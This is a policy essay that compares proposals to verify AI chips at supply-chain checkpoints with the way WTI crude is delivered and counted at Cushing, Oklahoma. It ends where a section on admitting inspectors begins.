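# Can AI compute be verified at a few delivery points, as WTI oil is delivered at Cushing?

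## Cushing, AI chips and the idea of checking supply where it is delivered

Compute verification means checking how much computing power a government or company has for artificial intelligence, where it is and how the owner uses it. Most of it has only been proposed. Many proposals start from the hardware, because AI developers need large numbers of specialised chips and a few companies make them. Inspectors could in principle count and identify the chips at a few places before they are shipped to buyers around the world.

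West Texas Intermediate (WTI) is a light, low-sulphur American crude oil whose price is a global benchmark. Traders fulfil the main WTI futures contract by delivering oil in a single town, Cushing, Oklahoma. The amount of oil stored there influences the price of tens of billions of dollars' worth of futures a day, according to Reuters' *US Oil Exports Surge, Draining Domestic Crude Inventories Toward Rock Bottom* (2026). Since one delivery point matters so much for oil, governments might hope to check AI chips at a few delivery points too. Whether they could depends on what happens at Cushing and on the route a chip takes from its designer to a data centre.

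### How oil changes hands at Cushing

In a futures contract, a buyer and a seller agree today on the price of goods to be delivered later. An archived energy glossary, *Key Terms*, defines the futures price as the price for delivering "a specified quantity of a commodity at a specified time and place". The place matters because moving oil costs money, so a barrel in Oklahoma rarely costs the same as one on the Texas coast. A refinery that will need crude in the summer can use futures to fix its costs in the spring. Most traders don't want the oil, so they make the opposite trade before the contract expires.

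The WTI contract on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) ends in physical delivery at Cushing, whereas some other futures end in cash settlement, with one side paying the other a price difference. Anyone who still holds a WTI contract after the last day of trading must deliver or accept oil, unless they use a short window to swap the contract for a related private deal. This makes Cushing a settlement hub, meaning that the contract follows the local price there. If the futures price moved far from the price of oil in Cushing as expiry approached, traders could buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one until the gap closed.

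NYMEX's *Light Sweet Crude Oil Futures* (2009) describes the delivery procedure. One contract covers 1,000 barrels, so at $70 a barrel it is worth $70,000. Trading stops three business days before the 25th of the month that precedes delivery. On the next business day, each remaining seller files a notice naming the pipeline or storage facility the oil will come from, and each remaining buyer files a notice of acceptance. The exchange's clearing house, which guarantees the contracts, then pairs buyers and sellers by the size of their positions. The buyer deposits the full value of the oil, and the seller deposits a sum that the exchange sets. The seller delivers the oil during the delivery month, and the buyer pays on or about the 20th of the following month.

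The seller may deliver at any pipeline or storage facility in Cushing that has pipeline access to the local tanks of the companies Enterprise, Enbridge or Plains. The buyer largely chooses how the transfer happens. The seller can pump the oil to another facility, or ownership can pass while the oil is in the pipeline system. If the seller agrees, the oil can also stay in its current tank and change owners.

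WTI oil delivered at Cushing must contain no more than 0.42% sulphur by weight and less than 1% water, sediment and other impurities. Its density must be between 37 and 42 degrees on the American Petroleum Institute's scale, on which lighter oils score higher. There are also maximum levels for acidity, nickel and vanadium. Oil within these limits is fungible, meaning any barrel can replace any other, and the buyer has no claim to oil from a particular well.

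The buyer and seller do much of the checking at Cushing. Either may hire an inspection company at its own expense, and the exchange does not vouch for the resulting certificate. This works fairly well when the two have opposed interests, since a buyer who accepts watery crude loses money. But a smuggler of AI chips and the smuggler's customer both want the inspector to find nothing.

*Why Cushing Matters*, a 2023 account by CME Group, which owns NYMEX, lists 16 major storage terminals at Cushing, 20 inbound pipelines, 16 outbound pipelines and more than 30 others linking sites within the hub. The whole hub covers only about 5,000 acres. The inbound lines can carry about 3.9 million barrels a day and the outbound lines about 3.3 million. Because the terminals are close together and well connected, a given grade of crude has the same price across the hub. On the Gulf Coast, where terminals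 stretch over some 600 miles, its price can differ between sites.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) report *What are tank bottoms?* (2026) distinguishes two measures of storage capacity. Shell capacity is the total volume a facility is designed to hold. Working capacity is the maximum safe fill minus the oil that must stay at the bottom for the pumps to function. For Cushing, CME Group quotes EIA figures from March 2022 of 94 million barrels of shell capacity and 78 million of working capacity. In June 2026, Reuters gave EIA's working figure as 78.4 million, spread over some 400 tanks. That number probably rests on older data, because EIA ended its regular capacity report, *Working and Net Available Shell Storage Capacity* (2024), with the figures for March 2024.

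### How a chip reaches a data centre

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI training and inference. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model until the model performs well, and inference is the running of the finished model. Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, where the general-purpose processor in an office computer does far fewer. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 are well-known examples. On its way to work, such a chip goes through six stages:

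1. Design. A company such as Nvidia or AMD draws up the circuits. It usually owns no chip factory, and what it sends to the manufacturer is a set of files.
2. Fabrication. A chip factory, or fab, prints the circuits onto discs of silicon and cuts them into individual dies. TSMC of Taiwan does this for almost all advanced processors. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and ASML of the Netherlands is their only maker.
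3. Packaging with memory. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data fast enough to keep them busy. TSMC's process for this is CoWoS. A complete accelerator first exists at the end of this step.
4. Server assembly. A manufacturer mounts the accelerators on boards and adds ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. An H100 server commonly holds eight accelerators, and newer designs can fill a whole rack.
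5. Distribution. The servers go to distributors and resellers, or straight to the largest customers.
6. Data centre. The operator installs the machines and either uses them or rents them out by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one accelerator for one hour.

Chips are tested along the way, first as dies and again as finished packages. A checkpoint here means any point on this route where somebody can count, identify, test or stop chips.

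### Why governments look at chips

An AI model is a file that a thief or a licensed user can copy in minutes, and the methods behind it spread through papers and the people who know them. Chips are physical objects that take months to make and have serial numbers. A government that wants to limit AI development, or to know how much of it another country is doing, can therefore control or track chips more easily than the other main ingredients.

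*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on chips rather than data centres, even though data centres are bigger and do not move. Engineers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a developer may not need a single conspicuous building, and inspectors may fail to find hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The chip supply chain is narrow at several stages. Scher and Thiergart would first locate chips, through declarations and inspections or by watching the fabs, and then keep them under observation. They would still monitor data centres, but expect to learn more from the chips.

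Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the work into three problems: bringing every new chip into monitored facilities, finding the chips that already exist outside them, and making sure that nobody uses monitored chips to break the rules. A checkpoint in the supply chain can help bring new chips under monitoring, but it can't find an accelerator that somebody bought three years ago and keeps in a warehouse. For new chips, they think it would be technically sufficient today to track each one from fabrication to installation, with a presumption against transfers to outsiders and a halt to production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. They leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which differ a good deal depending on who runs the checkpoint and for what purpose.

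### One state's border or several states' treaty

Discussions of chip checkpoints often confuse two different uses. One is export control, in which a state decides which foreign buyers may have its goods. The United States does this through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency that grants or refuses export licences. BIS can act under American law, keep its evidence secret and ignore chips that stay in the country. It worries mainly about diversion, in which a chip moves from its declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one.

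In an agreement between states, every party has to satisfy the others. Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China each checking that the other keeps a bilateral deal on AI development. A record of American exports would be of little use to China, which would want to know about the chips that American companies kept at home. Chinese officials would also have little reason to trust a count made only by American officials. The checkpoint would need foreign inspectors, or equipment that both sides trust, along with the consent of the country where the factory stands. The likely cheats would also be governments rather than smugglers. Scher and Thiergart design for well-resourced governments, which can pressure a factory's managers or tamper with the instruments in ways that few smugglers could.

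The two uses affect each other. Scher and Thiergart note that if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very good security around its models, it might manage the most advanced AI development through domestic regulation and need no agreement, at least in the short term. Export controls could also make a later agreement easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to take part. But they may also do harm, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, which would not pass through other countries' checkpoints.

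Verification also differs from control. Verification, as Scher and Thiergart use the word, gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Control means being able to stop a shipment. A customs officer who seizes a crate of accelerators may have no idea how many others got through the week before. An inspector who counts every package leaving a factory, but has no authority to hold any, can detect violations without directly preventing them. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking chip production and only three include export controls on AI chips.

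Verification depends heavily on coverage, the share of total supply that passes through a checkpoint, while control depends more on who has legal or physical power there. Controls that catch half of all smuggled chips still make smuggling more expensive, which might satisfy a government. But a count that misses half of production does little to prove that a rival has no secret stock.

### Hub, passage and bottleneck

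Cushing is concentrated only in the sense that people agree to deliver oil there. Most of the world's oil never goes there. An inspector at Cushing would not see a cargo shipped from Saudi Arabia to Japan, even though events at Cushing may affect its price. The hub's influence comes from the contract, and traders could write a different contract that named another town.

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula, is a transit passage that oil goes through because of where the wells and the customers are. The International Energy Agency's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports an average flow of 20 million barrels a day in 2025, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and about five times what all of Cushing's inbound pipelines can carry. Ships use channels two miles wide, and there are few alternative routes. Whoever controls such a passage can interrupt the trade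 without owning any of the oil, as Iran did after war broke out in February 2026. But about a third of the ships were still sailing in mid-November, when Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026) put vessel traffic at roughly 65% below its pre-war level. Tanker traffic then grew over the month while attacks on vessels also increased, according to Bloomberg's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026).

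Advanced packaging is a production bottleneck because very few firms can do it. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. A shipper can avoid a strait by taking another route, but a buyer can avoid a packaging bottleneck only by finding another factory with the equipment and experience to do the work. An accelerator can't be smuggled before it is packaged, but afterwards it can be shipped anywhere, and the factory can't control where it goes.

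An inspector would learn something different in each place. At a settlement hub, the inspector could measure the oil in the tanks that day, and at a strait, could see how much was moving and in which direction. At a packaging plant, the inspector could count the accelerators made and identify each one, but would have to rely on the seller to say where they were going. Chip supply might resemble any of the three, or one at the factory and another later in the supply chain. The question is which comparison fits, and whether it fits closely enough for governments to rely on a few checkpoints, given that chips, unlike crude oil, stay in use for years after delivery.

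## What Cushing's concentration gives, and what it does not

Cushing supplies a reference price that companies use across the Americas, and its oil stocks are easy to watch regularly. It offers very little power to stop oil from reaching somebody, which a government that took Cushing as a model might also want.

### A price used far from Oklahoma

The *Interim Staff Report* (2020) of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, describes how companies use the WTI futures price to value other oil. Sellers of American crude generally quote their price as a difference from WTI. If WTI is at $70 and a Texas grade sells at $2 below, the buyer pays $68. Many sales contracts use the average futures price over a calendar month. Companies also refer to WTI when they price oil in Canada, Mexico and parts of Central and South America, and neither the buyer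 nor the seller in such a sale needs to send oil to Cushing.

Traders exchange about 1.2 million WTI contracts on an average day. These represent 1.2 billion barrels, some 300 times what Cushing's inbound pipelines can bring in per day. Only about 1% of futures end in delivery, according to EIA's *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020). For example, open contracts for May 2020 delivery peaked at 634,727 on 2 April. At the close on 20 April, a day before expiry, the large traders that report to CFTC had promised to deliver on just 12,935.

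The few deliveries matter because they tie the futures price to real oil. But that price reflects only how scarce oil is at Cushing, and a government can't use it to learn who holds the oil or where it will go. The same would be true of the price for GPU-hours that computing power futures would be based on.

### Counting the oil in a few hundred tanks

Information about Cushing's stocks comes mainly from a weekly form. EIA requires selected pipeline and tank operators to report by 5 p.m. on Monday how much crude they held at 7 a.m. Eastern Time the previous Friday. They give measured quantities, corrected to a standard temperature because oil expands when warm, and leave out water and sediment. For Cushing, they report the oil in their tank farms in three Oklahoma counties. EIA estimates that the form takes 27 minutes to complete. A company that fails to file risks a civil penalty of up to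 $13,273 a day, and knowingly giving a false answer is a crime.

EIA chooses its weekly sample to cover 90% of each quantity. An older EIA list has only about 50 respondents for the whole country. Every operator of a crude tank farm or pipeline files a similar form each month, according to EIA's *Supporting Statement for Petroleum Supply Reporting System* (2026), so a fuller count follows the weekly estimate.

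The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, also publishes weekly figures, in its *Weekly Statistical Bulletin*. These are only a limited check on EIA's figures, because API uses exact copies of the data that companies send to EIA. If a company measured its tanks wrongly, both sets of figures would contain the mistake.

Private firms provide a more independent check. One, AlphaBBL, uses drones, planes and satellites to estimate the oil in Cushing's tanks. It found that stocks fell by 500,000 barrels between 29 May and 2 June 2026, according to a Reuters story in BOE Report. This fits the official figures, in which stocks fell by about 800,000 barrels over the full week to 5 June.

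Many large tanks have a floating roof, which rests on the oil and sinks as the tank empties. An analyst can work out the oil level from the shadow that the tank wall casts on the roof in a satellite image. Wood Mackenzie's *Cushing crude stocks sit less than 2 mmbbls above operational floor* (2026) points out that satellites cannot measure the oil in fixed-roof tanks or underground caverns. The company says its own monitoring covers all three kinds of storage, but it sells the data and so has a reason to stress the weakness of satellites.

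This works because Cushing's few hundred tanks do not move and their operators are known. An observer who misjudges a tank one week can check it again the next, and an error of a few per cent in the total does little harm for most purposes. Operators also have little to gain from hiding a tank. By contrast, a satellite above a warehouse could not show how many accelerators were inside.

Even at Cushing, the total depends on what EIA counts. In June 2011, EIA (2011) began to count the oil in Cushing's tanks separately from the oil in its pipelines. Of the 60 million barrels EIA recorded at the hub on 17 April 2020, about 2 million were in transit. The distinction mattered that month because traders urgently wanted to know how much storage space was left.

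### Two gluts

Around 2011, crude from North Dakota and Canada was reaching Cushing faster than outbound pipelines could carry it. WTI fell far below Brent, the North Sea benchmark, because refiners on the coast had no cheap way to get the surplus. Companies at Cushing built more tanks, and working storage capacity grew by 29% in a year, to 61.9 million barrels in March 2012, according to EIA's *Working crude oil storage capacity at Cushing, Oklahoma rises* (2012).

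More tanks could hold the surplus, but getting it to the refineries took pipelines. In 2012 the owners of the Seaway pipeline, which had carried oil north from the Gulf Coast, reversed its flow, and other southbound capacity followed. By 2015 there was ample capacity from Cushing to the coast, and WTI had been only about $2 a barrel below Brent for some months, according to an EIA analysis in Eurasia Review, *Crude Oil Storage Capacity And Inventories Have Increased In Cushing, Oklahoma*. EIA by then considered it more useful to assess storage at Cushing and on the Gulf Coast together.

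During the glut, the WTI price was a badly misleading guide to how plentiful oil was worldwide, because it partly reflected a shortage of pipeline capacity in Oklahoma.

The glut of April 2020 was worldwide. The pandemic had cut American refineries' use of crude by 24% from a year earlier, and the surplus went into storage. On 20 April the May WTI contract opened at $17.73 a barrel, fell below zero at about 2:08 p.m., reached minus $40.32 at 2:29 and settled at minus $37.63. The June contract, also for WTI delivered at Cushing, settled $58.06 higher, at $20.43.

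The contract had one more day to trade. Holders with no access to a tank or pipeline could not take delivery, so they needed to sell to somebody who could, and they found few buyers. Some paid others to take the contracts. CFTC staff counted 108,593 open contracts at the start of that day's session, 69% more than the average for the same stage over the previous year. They covered about 109 million barrels, while Cushing's total working storage was 76 million.

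According to EIA, the tanks held 58 million barrels of oil, or 76% of working capacity. But companies may already have leased much of the remaining space, leaving it unavailable to newcomers. A satellite could show that a tank was empty, but not whether it was leased.

Lack of storage explains why some traders were desperate to sell. It doesn't fully explain why the price fell almost $40 in 20 minutes, or why the same contract settled at $10.01 the next day, when there was hardly more storage. CFTC staff said they had not identified the root cause. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, Berkovitz (2020) called the staff's work "incomplete and inadequate" for this reason.

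EIA judged that negative prices were mainly confined to the financial market and that few sellers would pay to get rid of oil. Brent, for example, closed at $19.33 on 21 April. But for a few hours, the shortage of storage space at Cushing also disturbed the pricing of oil that might never go there. CFTC staff noted that two indices of sour (high-sulphur) crude also turned negative on 20 April, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq use these indices to price their exports to the United States.

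### The shortage of 2026

The next crisis at Cushing began when Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to tankers. Foreign refiners bought American crude instead, and US exports reached a record 5.6 million barrels a day in May 2026. Cushing's stocks fell below 20 million barrels in the week ending 19 June and stayed there until the week ending 10 July, according to EIA. On 17 July they were about 19.4 million, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

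Much of that oil was probably tank bottoms, the oil that has to stay in place for the pumps to work. Some tanks have outlets at the base and can be emptied completely, but others can't. Water and sediment also settle at the bottom, so the last of the oil may not meet the quality standards of refiners and exporters. A hub can therefore run out of usable oil while its reported stocks are still in the millions of barrels.

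Nobody seems to know exactly what the minimum is. EIA was still reviewing a pilot study of it in July. Wood Mackenzie used the lowest level it had recorded, 26.7% of capacity, as a guide to the minimum. In early June it thought stocks were less than 2 million barrels above that level. By EIA's figures, stocks later fell to about 25% of working capacity. Either the minimum was lower than Wood Mackenzie believed or the two organisations measure stocks and capacity differently.

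WTI usually costs less than Brent because moving oil from Oklahoma to the sea is expensive. In late June and again in early July, the five-day average price of WTI rose above Brent's. Bloomberg Law's *Permian Pipeline Flows Hit Highs as Cushing Inventories Dwindle* (2026) had already reported on 11 June that a key pipeline from the Permian Basin, the large oilfield of west Texas and New Mexico, was carrying its maximum volume to Cushing. But as Wood Mackenzie observed, these flows took oil from other hubs whose stocks were also low. High prices at Cushing could redistribute American oil but could not replace the oil stuck behind the strait.

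In 2020, Cushing had more empty storage space than a trader could rent, and in 2026 its reported stocks included oil that no one could pump out. Both figures could be accurate and still mislead people about what was available. A count of accelerators could mislead in the same way if many were broken or waiting for electricity.

### Buying up the oil behind the price

Since a small amount of oil at Cushing can affect the value of many contracts, a trader may profit by controlling that oil. The CFTC (2014) announced a $13 million penalty against Parnon Energy, two Arcadia companies and two of their traders, whom it had accused of manipulating WTI futures in early 2008.

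According to the complaint, the scheme exploited the price gap between oil for delivery in one month and oil for delivery in the next. The traders first bet that the nearer month would become more expensive relative to the later one. They then bought physical WTI and held it until after the futures contract expired, which made oil at Cushing seem scarce and widened the gap. Before selling the oil, they bet that the gap would shrink. They then sold quickly, at a loss, which helped shrink it.

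At one point the traders owned 4.6 million barrels, about two-thirds of what the CFTC expected to be available at Cushing at the end of the month, according to Gulf News' *Arcadia traders settle US oil rigging suit for 13m*. The CFTC said the traders lost $15 million on the oil and made $50 million on futures and other derivatives. The defendants settled, so the allegations never went to trial. The settlement barred them for three years from holding forward contracts for more than 3 million barrels of crude.

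EIA's weekly survey would not have revealed such a scheme, because operators report all the oil in their tanks, whoever owns it. The total could look normal while one group controlled most of the oil for sale. The CFTC has separate information about futures: as of 2020, any trader with at least 350 contracts for a single month had to report its positions. The traders stopped in 2008 when they learned that regulators were investigating, but the penalty came six years later. Similarly, a government that had counted every chip at a site would still need to find out who controlled them.

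### How little oil goes through Cushing

American refineries used about 16.9 million barrels of crude a day in April 2019. Even if every pipeline into Cushing had been full and none of the oil had been exported, the hub could have handled less than a quarter of that amount. According to CFTC staff, Cushing has 44% of the crude storage in the Midwest but about 11% of the country's commercial crude storage. In mid-July 2026, it held less than 5% of the country's commercial crude stocks.

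Much American oil now goes directly from Texas oilfields to ports on the Gulf Coast. American oil exports in May 2026 far exceeded the total capacity of Cushing's outbound pipelines.

Some pricing has moved away from Cushing along with the oil. Traders also use prices for WTI Houston, on the coast, and WTI Midland, named after a city in the Permian Basin. In June 2023 the price-reporting firm Platts added cargoes of WTI Midland to Dated Brent, its benchmark for North Sea crude, according to CME Group. American oil that never passes through Cushing can therefore help set the price of Brent, WTI's main rival.

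CME Group, which earns money from the Cushing contract, took this as a sign of growing American supply and expected more oil to reach the hub. But according to the Reuters story in BOE Report, Cushing's direct influence on world prices has waned over two decades as production grew elsewhere, especially in Texas. The shift is only partial, because sellers still price much of the other American crude at a premium or discount to WTI. Cushing has far more influence over oil prices than over access to oil.

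### Watching a hub and closing it

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that trade, money and information often come to flow through a few central hubs, and that a state with authority over one of them can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

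A state needs physical or legal control over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it use that control. One of Farrell and Newman's examples is SWIFT, the Belgian-based network through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Together, the United States and its allies could make SWIFT hand over information and cut others off. On the internet, the United States could collect a great deal of data from the American companies and cables that carry much of the traffic, but it lacked the institutions to force those companies to shut other countries out.

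The United States can monitor oil very well at Cushing, but only the oil that is in Oklahoma. It could presumably stop deliveries there too, but this would mainly hurt refineries in the American Midwest, which cannot import crude by sea. A foreign rival could buy its oil elsewhere, though the disruption might well raise the price.

Farrell and Newman wrote that international oil markets are varied enough to have "no single point of control". That claim is fair for Cushing, but less so for the Strait of Hormuz, which comes closer to being such a point.

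Farrell and Newman also explain that hubs tend to last because each newcomer gains by joining the network others already use, and a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once. This may be why WTI at Cushing has remained a benchmark even though so much of the oil has gone elsewhere. But an inspector at a hub needs the goods themselves to keep arriving there.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies Farrell and Newman's ideas to the inputs that AI depends on. Each input tends to be a small part of the final cost, so a higher price matters little to the buyer, and the main danger is losing the input altogether. If that is right, any power a chip checkpoint gives governments would come much more from its influence over supply than from its influence over price.

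### Five questions for a checkpoint

Cushing's history suggests five questions to ask about any place where governments might check chips.

1. How much of the supply passes through it? Traders can keep using a benchmark while most of the oil goes elsewhere. Inspectors who saw only a quarter of new chips would have to estimate the rest.

2. Can inspectors tell one unit from another? Operators at Cushing mix and blend oil, so nobody can say whether a barrel in this week's total was there last week. This hardly matters to a refiner. It would matter a great deal to an inspector who suspected that somebody had diverted part of a shipment.

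3. How long does a check stay true? EIA counts stocks every week because they change so quickly. It used to survey storage capacity once or twice a year, but in 2026 it proposed to collect those figures only when needed, such as in an emergency. Companies can switch a tank to another product or build a new one, and they can enlarge a salt cavern by pumping in water, so the survey soon goes out of date. A factory's record of the chips it made would remain correct, but its record of where they were might be wrong within days.

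4. What does it cost to go around it? A Texas producer with a pipeline to the coast can avoid Cushing at no extra cost, while companies had to add pipeline capacity to relieve the glut of 2011. The cost may also fall over time if governments use the checkpoint to block others. Farrell and Newman note that when the United States initially cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from global suppliers, China appears to have begun a major rethink of its dependence on foreign chipmakers.

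5. Who has authority there? American law applies to everyone who stores oil at Cushing. EIA can demand figures, CFTC can take manipulators to court and the exchange can set the terms of delivery. A chip checkpoint under a treaty would have no such single authority behind it.

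## Finding the points that chips must pass, and judging how long they will last

Pipelines bring some of the oil from many thousands of wells together at Cushing, whereas accelerators are made in a few factories and then shipped around the world. A government that wants to see most new chips therefore has to look near the start of the supply chain, well before the chips are delivered. The narrowest points are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and China is already building a supply chain that avoids them.

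### Measuring how narrow a stage is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each company's share of a market, add the squares and multiply the sum by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Four companies with a quarter each score 2,500, since each contributes 0.25 × 0.25 × 10,000 = 625. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which is equivalent to between five and six equal-sized companies.

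Akimitsu calculates the index for several stages of AI production, using 2025 market figures:

| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Top company, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
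| Cloud computing | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

The packaging score is TSMC's share squared. Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small companies that a source lumps together, so the true score could be slightly higher. If a single rival did the remaining 10% of the work, the score would be 8,200. The cloud score is a rougher guide because it is based on revenue rather than how much computing power each company owns.

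The index counts companies rather than buildings, so if TSMC opened ten more packaging plants, the score would still be 8,100, but inspectors would have ten more places to visit.

### From lithography to a finished accelerator

ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography is as narrow as a stage can be. But ASML sells machines, and each machine can print many kinds of chip for years. An inspector there could record who bought a machine without learning how many accelerators it later helped to make. A refusal to sell also leaves the buyer with alternatives. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines, yet it mass-produces chips of the 7-nanometre class with older ones, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. (Smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips.)

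The next stage is fabrication, and 92% of leading-edge production is in Taiwan, according to Akimitsu. TSMC lists six of what it calls Gigafabs, while Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists nine TSMC sites with dozens of fabs. Many of these fabs make older kinds of chip, since the Gigafabs' processes range from 130 nanometres down to 2. Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors, on a smaller scale.

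Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies, according to Epoch AI. Inspection would therefore be easier at a CoWoS plant, where nearly everything would be relevant, than in a fab, where an inspector would have to pick out the AI dies from a much larger stream of other products.

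Three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the number of stacks they supply limits how many accelerators a factory can finish. Nvidia's Blackwell chips carry eight stacks each, so eight million stacks are enough for at most a million chips. Inspectors could compare the stacks that enter a packaging plant with the accelerators that leave it, allowing for packages that fail. To hide production, the memory maker and the packaging company, who are usually in different countries, would have to falsify their records in matching ways. Outsiders already attempt something similar with public information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database that estimates how much memory, packaging and advanced logic the main designers use.

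TSMC's packaging plants are few enough to list. TweakTown's *TSMC is already buying equipment for two CoWoS advanced packaging plants* names five packaging and testing factories, in Hsinchu, Tainan, Longtan, Taichung and Zhunan. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan, Projected to Nearly Triple* (2024) adds another plant in Zhunan, a converted factory in Tainan and a new site at Chiayi. In January 2026, TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* reported that the converted Tainan factory would get a second building and that both would focus on CoWoS. The Chiayi plant was originally meant mainly for other kinds of packaging. Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports that it has begun mass production and that TSMC plans two more facilities there.

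That makes six places in Taiwan, with perhaps eight to ten plants between them. Some of the plants are unfinished, and some may never handle accelerators. An inspectorate could afford to keep inspectors at all of them.

### From the factory to the data centre

After packaging, the supply chain widens to at least ten companies. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron build servers, and companies such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE sell them. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* also names Flex, Jabil and Sanmina as assemblers of AI hardware in Mexico. There does not seem to be a public list of these companies' plants.

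Assembly also moves between countries, so an inspector posted to an assembly plant might find a few years later that the work had gone elsewhere. China supplied 60.4% of US imports of computer equipment in 2017 and 2% in the first half of 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. In those six months, Taiwan sent the United States $72.2 billion of AI servers and Mexico sent $60.4 billion.

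Taiwan is an island, so every accelerator that TSMC packages there for a foreign buyer has to leave through a Taiwanese port or airport. Taiwan's customs service could therefore see most of the world's new accelerators, but it would know only their declared destination, which may be a stop along the way. Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose by 146% in the year to June 2026, and 93.9% of Mexico's server exports went to the United States, according to S&P Global (2026). Taiwanese export records would show many server parts going to Mexico, although most of them probably ended up in American data centres.

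Customs records in the exporting and importing countries can also disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, and others go through middlemen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names three major distributors: TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely sell to the final customer and instead supply resellers around the world, many of them small. A large customer can avoid a checkpoint at these distributors by buying direct, and the distributors may not know who the reseller's customer will be.

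Ownership becomes more concentrated again at the far end. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. About 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Inspectors could account for most chips by starting with these five American companies, but a cheat would more likely be among the owners of the other 29%.

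It is also easier to find out who owns AI chips than which building they are in. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them. Someone who knows which building the chips are in still can't be sure who uses them, because customers can rent them remotely (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

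### Coverage against knowledge of the buyer

The places that see the most chips tend to know the least about where they are going:

| Point | Coverage of new accelerators | Does the operator know the final buyer? | Main authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Very high, but indirect | No | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Very high, mixed with other chips | No, only the company that ordered the dies | Taiwan |
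| HBM | High, but some accelerators use other memory | No | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | About 90% at one company | Usually only the chip's designer | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | High in total, low at any one plant | Sometimes | Taiwan, Mexico and others |
| Distributors and resellers | Partial | Often only the next buyer | Many countries |
| Ports | High when leaving Taiwan, lower elsewhere | Only the declared recipient | Each customs service |
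| Data centres | High for the largest owners | The owner, but perhaps not the remote user | Host country |

Packaging looks like the best place to count chips, since few other products pass through and the plants are in a handful of known places. But TSMC's customer there is the chip's designer, so to learn the final owner, inspectors would have to ask Nvidia, whose chips make up about 86% of AI accelerators, and then everyone who resold the chips.

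A company at a narrow point can even be wrong about who its customer is. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC made more than two million dies for shell companies of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, after American export controls took effect. Officially, TSMC had made such dies for Sophgo, another Chinese firm. Reverse engineering then showed that they matched the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and maintained that it had followed the rules.

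Huawei's later 910C accelerator contains two dies, so two million dies would be enough for about a million accelerators. Because TSMC shipped the dies unpackaged, an inspector who counted only finished accelerators at TSMC's packaging plants would have missed them all. A checkpoint at packaging would need a second count at the fabs, covering any AI dies that leave for packaging elsewhere.

### Who would let the inspectors in

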